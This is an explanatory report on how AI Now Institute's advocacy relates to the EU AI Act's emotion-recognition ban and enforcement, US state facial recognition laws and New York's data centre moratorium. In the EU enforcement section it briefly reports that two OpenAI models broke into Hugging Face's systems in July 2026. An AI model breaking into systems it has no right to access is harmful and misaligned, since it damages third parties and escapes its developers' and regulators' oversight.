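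The final Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect in February 2025, and other emotion recognition counts as high-risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. The ban therefore covers job interviews and schools, but not insurance. It also does not cover pain assessment, because the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, treat pain as a physical state and not an emotion. AlgorithmWatch complains in *The AI Omnibus* that authorities can still use the technology on migrants.

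The recitals express "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of emotion recognition, which was also AI Now's argument. They do not cite the institute, and many psychologists had made the same criticism by 2019. The EU's data protection authorities are a more likely influence. In June 2021 they jointly recommended prohibiting emotion recognition in almost all cases, with exceptions such as health. AI Now had called for a ban earlier, but without a citation or a personal link, this is another parallel outcome.

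### Enforcement and the omnibus

The GPAI duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The code of practice came out that July, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers can sign it or show compliance in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, while Meta refused.

The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office is responsible for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with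 a 36-person team*.

That July, two OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段*, reported that Benifei complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. On 24 August the office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. It also described an open letter urging the EU to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The signatories pointed out that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves, a weakness similar to the one Gebru and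 colleagues had warned about.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, who signed the 2023 brief, now chairs the scientific panel that can alert the Commission to models posing systemic risks. He took the post after the law was written, so his role is not evidence that the brief influenced it.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through its "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify digital regulation. The four duties in Article 53 and the computing threshold did not change, although an industry group had told Euronews (2025) that the threshold was outdated. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave the AI Office wider authority over AI systems whose developer, or a company in the same group, made the underlying model. It also removed the Commission's power to formally approve the code of practice through an implementing act. Lawmakers reasoned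 that the code has "limited legal effect" because signing it does not create a presumption that a developer complies.

A bigger change was the delay to the rules for high-risk uses. The rules for hiring, credit and similar systems will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2028. For the moment, the EU can enforce its rules on general-purpose models but not most of its rules on high-risk uses, although in 2021 the Commission had planned to regulate uses and largely leave those models alone.

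AI Now's criticism of the EU has since moved from the Act to public spending. Its *Redirecting Europe's AI Industrial Policy* (2024) argued that plans to put large sums into AI needed "urgent public scrutiny", and that competitiveness and sovereignty were too narrow and ill-defined to justify them. The Green Web Foundation, whose staff contributed a chapter to the report, wrote in *What should Europe's nascent industrial policy for AI mean?* that the EU's course was further entrenching the dominance of big technology companies. The GPAI rules do little about that dominance. They use computing power to decide which developers have extra safety duties, but do not limit how much of it one company can control.

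## State limits on facial recognition and data centres

The United States has no general federal law on facial recognition, so most limits on it come from states and cities. The software turns a picture of a face into a numerical template and compares it with stored templates, to confirm a person's identity or to identify an unknown person. AI Now first asked governments to regulate the technology, and a year later asked them to halt much of its use.

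### From regulation to a halt

AI Now's 2018 annual report called for "stringent regulation" of facial recognition and affect recognition. It recommended national laws with strong oversight, clear limits and public transparency. It said that communities should have the right to reject these technologies, and that telling people about them was not enough.

AI Now's 2019 report recommended that governments and businesses stop using facial recognition in "sensitive social and political contexts" until the risks were fully understood and adequate rules were in place. It also recommended that states pass biometric privacy laws like Illinois's and extend them to public agencies. In January 2020 Whittaker told the House Committee on Oversight and Reform that the use of facial recognition in such contexts should be halted. She argued that better accuracy would not solve the problem, because governments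 and companies could still use an accurate system to monitor and control people.

San Francisco, Somerville in Massachusetts, and Oakland barred their own agencies from using facial recognition in mid-2019. That October, California adopted a three-year moratorium on its use in police body cameras, which lapsed at the start of 2023. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and its state affiliates had campaigned for these measures, all of which were adopted before AI Now called for a halt.

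In September 2020 AI Now published *Regulating Biometrics*, a collection of international case studies edited by Kak. One chapter, by Jameson Spivack and Clare Garvie of Georgetown University, sorted American proposals into bans, moratoriums and laws that allow facial recognition under certain conditions. States tried all three approaches in 2020 and 2021.

Illinois had already passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008. The law requires companies to get written consent before they collect a fingerprint, voiceprint or face scan. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. The ACLU of Illinois pushed for the law after Pay By Touch, a company that let shoppers pay by fingerprint, went bankrupt and left it unclear who would get its customers' data.

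The Illinois law predates AI Now by nine years, so the institute's role was to recommend it to other states. It is still one of the few American laws with real force against private companies. In 2022 the ACLU used it to obtain a settlement that stopped Clearview AI from selling access to its face database to most private businesses nationwide. By comparison, the FTC's Rite Aid order bound a single company. Illinois weakened the law in 2024 by limiting each person to one award for repeated scans of the same kind. The law still exempts public agencies, which AI Now wanted other states' laws to cover.

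### Four states, four kinds of limit

Washington State passed its facial recognition law in March 2020, and it took effect in July 2021. State and local agencies may use the technology if they give notice of their plans, publish an accountability report on the system's purpose, error rates and likely effects on civil rights, take public comments and hold community meetings. Police need a warrant for ongoing surveillance or real-time identification, except in emergencies or when a court order allows its use to find a missing person or identify a dead person. They cannot treat a match as the only basis for probable cause.

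That procedure is close to AI Now's algorithmic impact assessment. But the law permits uses of facial recognition that AI Now had, three months earlier, asked governments to halt. Microsoft was the bill's main corporate supporter and employed its sponsor, Senator Joe Nguyen. The ACLU of Washington opposed the bill because it wanted a moratorium instead.

Maine's law is much stricter. Since October 2021 it has prohibited state and local officials, including police and public schools, from using facial recognition, with a few exceptions. Police investigating a serious crime can ask the FBI or the state's motor vehicle bureau to run a search if they have probable cause to believe that the unidentified person in an image committed it. They can also request a search to identify someone who is dead, missing or in danger. A match alone does not justify an arrest or a search, and people can sue over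 violations. The ACLU of Maine led the campaign, Representative Grayson Lookner sponsored the bill, and the legislature passed it unanimously. Governor Janet Mills let it become law without her signature.

Maine's facial recognition law came closest to AI Now's position on government use, though its exceptions allow some of the police searches that worried the institute most. The law does not apply to private companies, which AI Now's proposed halt would have covered.

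New York's limits apply only to schools, but they closely follow the 2019 recommendation. The Lockport school district, near Buffalo, bought a facial recognition system with state money and switched it on in January 2020. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) and local parents opposed the system, and the NYCLU sued the state education department that June. The legislature passed a moratorium in July, and Governor Andrew Cuomo signed it in December. The moratorium barred schools from buying or using biometric identification until at least July 2022, and required a study before the education commissioner could allow it again.

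The state halted facial recognition in schools before studying it, and published the study in August 2023. The study found that the risks might outweigh the benefits, and noted that many school shooters were current students, whom a system designed to detect outsiders would not flag. The following month the commissioner, Betty Rosa, barred schools from using facial recognition but let districts decide about other biometric tools, such as fingerprint readers for lunch payments.

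The moratorium is also the state measure with the closest personal connection to AI Now. Richardson, formerly of the NYCLU, and Stefanie Coyle, an NYCLU lawyer, wrote a chapter about Lockport for *Regulating Biometrics*. The collection appeared two months after the legislature voted, so it cannot have shaped the bill. The chapter shows that AI Now was in contact with the campaign, but credit for the moratorium belongs to the NYCLU and the Lockport parents.

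Virginia adopted a ban and loosened it within 16 months. Its 2021 law, sponsored by Delegate Lashrecse Aird, prohibited local and campus police, but not the state police, from buying or using facial recognition unless the legislature specifically authorised it. The Virginian-Pilot had reported that detectives in Norfolk were using Clearview AI without the public's knowledge, and the bill won broad support from both parties. Police organisations objected, and in 2022 the legislature replaced the ban with a list of permitted uses, including identifying suspects, witnesses, victims and missing people.

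The new rules still barred police from using the software to track people in public in real time, and a match could not establish probable cause. The software had to score at least 98% for true matches in federal tests, with little variation between demographic groups. Virginia had arguably done what AI Now's 2019 wording allowed by halting the technology until adequate rules were in place, though AI Now and the police would disagree about whether these rules were adequate.

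No known testimony or citation connects AI Now with the passage of the laws in Washington, Maine or Virginia, though it could have sent a letter or given a briefing that was not publicised. These laws and the New York moratorium are best treated as parallel outcomes. Similar limits have since spread to other states. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology counted 15 states that restricted police use of facial recognition at the end of 2024, including Washington, Maine and Virginia. Most regulated the technology without banning it.

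### The case against bans

Police argue that facial recognition gives investigators a lead, which they then have to check, and that a ban deprives them of such leads in urgent cases. The gunman who killed five people at the Capital Gazette newspaper in Maryland in 2018 refused to identify himself, and fingerprint results were slow to arrive, so police identified him by running his photograph through a state database. Supporters also say the technology helps find missing children and trafficking victims, and that without it detectives would rely more on eyewitnesses, who are unreliable.

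Industry groups made a related argument at the hearing where Whittaker testified. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation and Jake Parker of the Security Industry Association opposed a ban and said the best systems were highly accurate. A federal study published in December 2019 gave some support to their claim about accuracy. It found that many algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Black and Asian faces than for white faces, but that the differences were small for some of the most accurate algorithms.

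Accuracy has improved since then, which weakens the case for a ban based on error rates alone. The argument that detectives will check each lead is less convincing. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after software matched his old driving licence photograph to a blurry image from a shop camera. A guard who had seen only the video then picked him out of a photo line-up, so the check repeated the mistake. Rules like Virginia's and Washington's partly address this problem by making police find other evidence, but they do much less to address Whittaker's objection to systems that work well.

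### The data centre toolkit

AI Now's work on data centres, the buildings full of servers that train and run AI, is much easier to trace. The first version of the institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026) came out on 3 December 2025. Kate Brennan and Alli Finn wrote it after consulting dozens of community groups, technical experts and policymakers. They argued that data centres raise electricity bills, use scarce water and create few permanent jobs, and that limits on building them should go "hand in hand" with bans on harmful uses of AI.

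The toolkit lists policy options for officials and marks existing and proposed laws as strong or weak examples. Towns and counties can ban data centres or pause approvals for at least 180 days. States can adopt a moratorium, review every project able to use 20 megawatts or more, and make data centres pay the full cost of the power lines and generation they need.

Local Progress, a network of local elected officials, turned the toolkit into a shorter guide for its members in 2026. *No Buildout For Billionaires* says it is "adapted from" the toolkit and thanks AI Now for its leadership. It reuses several of the toolkit's examples, including the ban on large data centres in Groton, Connecticut, and a 180-day pause in Coweta County, Georgia. It gives firmer advice, telling officials to try for a ban first and, if they need more time, to pass a moratorium, preferably for at least a year.

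No document comparable to the Local Progress memo exists for the facial recognition laws. However, Local Progress is not a government, and the memo's proposals would become policy if a council adopted them. The AI Now Institute also lists Local Progress among the toolkit's contributors and endorsers, so the network was partly adapting advice it had helped to write. Local Progress cites moratoriums in Denver and New Orleans as models, but does not suggest that either city used the toolkit.

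### New York's bill and Hochul's order

On 4 June 2026, New York's legislature passed a bill that would stop the state's environmental department from issuing permits to large data centres for one year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026) applies the pause to data centres with a peak demand of 20 megawatts or more, but exempts permit renewals and projects already under construction when the pause takes effect. Separate electricity and water rates would make large data centres pay the costs of serving them, and each new project would need a public hearing in the host community. The department would have up to 18 months to report on the industry's effects, so the pause could end before the report is finished.

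Building unions tried to stop the bill at the last minute. In *Legislature moves ahead on plan to slow data centers*, Roy (2026) reported that they argued a moratorium would lead to job losses and send projects elsewhere, even after it ended. Republicans agreed, and added that the state was taking control away from local governments. The Assembly approved the bill by 102 votes to 39, largely along party lines. In Maine, Mills had vetoed a similar moratorium.

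On jobs, the toolkit argues that a data centre can run with a few dozen employees. Local Progress cites one in Rockland County, New York, that is receiving a $77 million tax break for promising a single job. That is a good argument against subsidies, but it does not answer the unions, whose members would build the data centres. The risk that projects will move is also real. The AI Now Institute acknowledges that a local moratorium can push construction into the next county, and a state moratorium can likewise push it into the next state. Another objection is that slowing construction would help China overtake the American AI industry, though a pause in one state would probably have little effect on that.

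Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign the bill that summer. On 14 July she issued Executive Order 62, the first statewide moratorium in the country, which pauses certain state environmental permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more. The bill's threshold is 20 megawatts, so a 30-megawatt project would have to wait under the bill but not under the order. Local Progress equates 100 megawatts with the electricity used by 80,000 homes, which puts the order's threshold at roughly 40,000 homes and the bill's at 16,000.

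The order is narrower in other ways too. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) explains that the order does not affect local permits or applications that the state had already judged complete, and that it lacks the bill's detailed rules on renewable energy, labour and payments to host communities. It could last longer, however. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order sets no deadline and runs until the state completes an environmental impact statement, which Hochul expects to take about a year. But a later governor could revoke the order more easily than a law.

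### Whether the toolkit shaped either text

The bill and the toolkit both include a statewide pause, public hearings, full payment of costs and a 20-megawatt threshold. The shared threshold is weaker evidence of AI Now's influence than it appears, because AI Now proposed it for state review and for charging costs, not for a moratorium. The US energy secretary had also already used the figure in October 2025, when he asked federal regulators for rules on connecting large users to the grid.

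In the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026), Gonzalez, the bill's Senate sponsor, thanked her Assembly counterpart, the campaign group Food & Water Watch and a coalition of environmental justice organisations, but did not name AI Now. She also mentioned more than 60 memos of support without saying who sent them, so AI Now may have written one. The institute did not sign the campaign's March letter, published by Food & Water Watch (2026), or the July letter urging Hochul to approve the bill.

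At least five signatories of the March letter, including Data & Society, MediaJustice and Greenpeace USA, had endorsed the toolkit, so some of its ideas may have reached Albany through them. But the best-documented borrowing is the toolkit's own use of Food & Water Watch's demand for a nationwide moratorium, which it cites as a "strong example". Food & Water Watch's *100+ Groups to Gov. Hochul* (2026) says the group was the first national organisation to make that demand, in October 2025. Local groups were also fighting individual projects across New York. On this evidence, the bill and the order developed alongside the toolkit rather than from it, and Food & Water Watch has the better claim to have influenced the bill.

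AI Now is more visible in the campaign to get the bill signed. On 19 October it held a "People's AI Assembly" in Manhattan with the media organisation More Perfect Union. The actress Ilana Glazer asked Mayor Mamdani on stage whether he would push Hochul to sign, and he answered "yes" (Yildirim, 2026, *Zohran Mamdani Backs Major Expansion of New York's Data Center Moratorium*). The legislature had passed the bill four months earlier, so the event could affect only Hochul's decision.

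*Hochul Adds New Restrictions to Data Center Development in New York* (Hallum, 2026) reports that Hochul announced further transparency and incident-reporting requirements for data centres in September. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reported on 2 December that the bill was still unsigned and on its way to the governor, and that Gonzalez had spoken at a rally that day.
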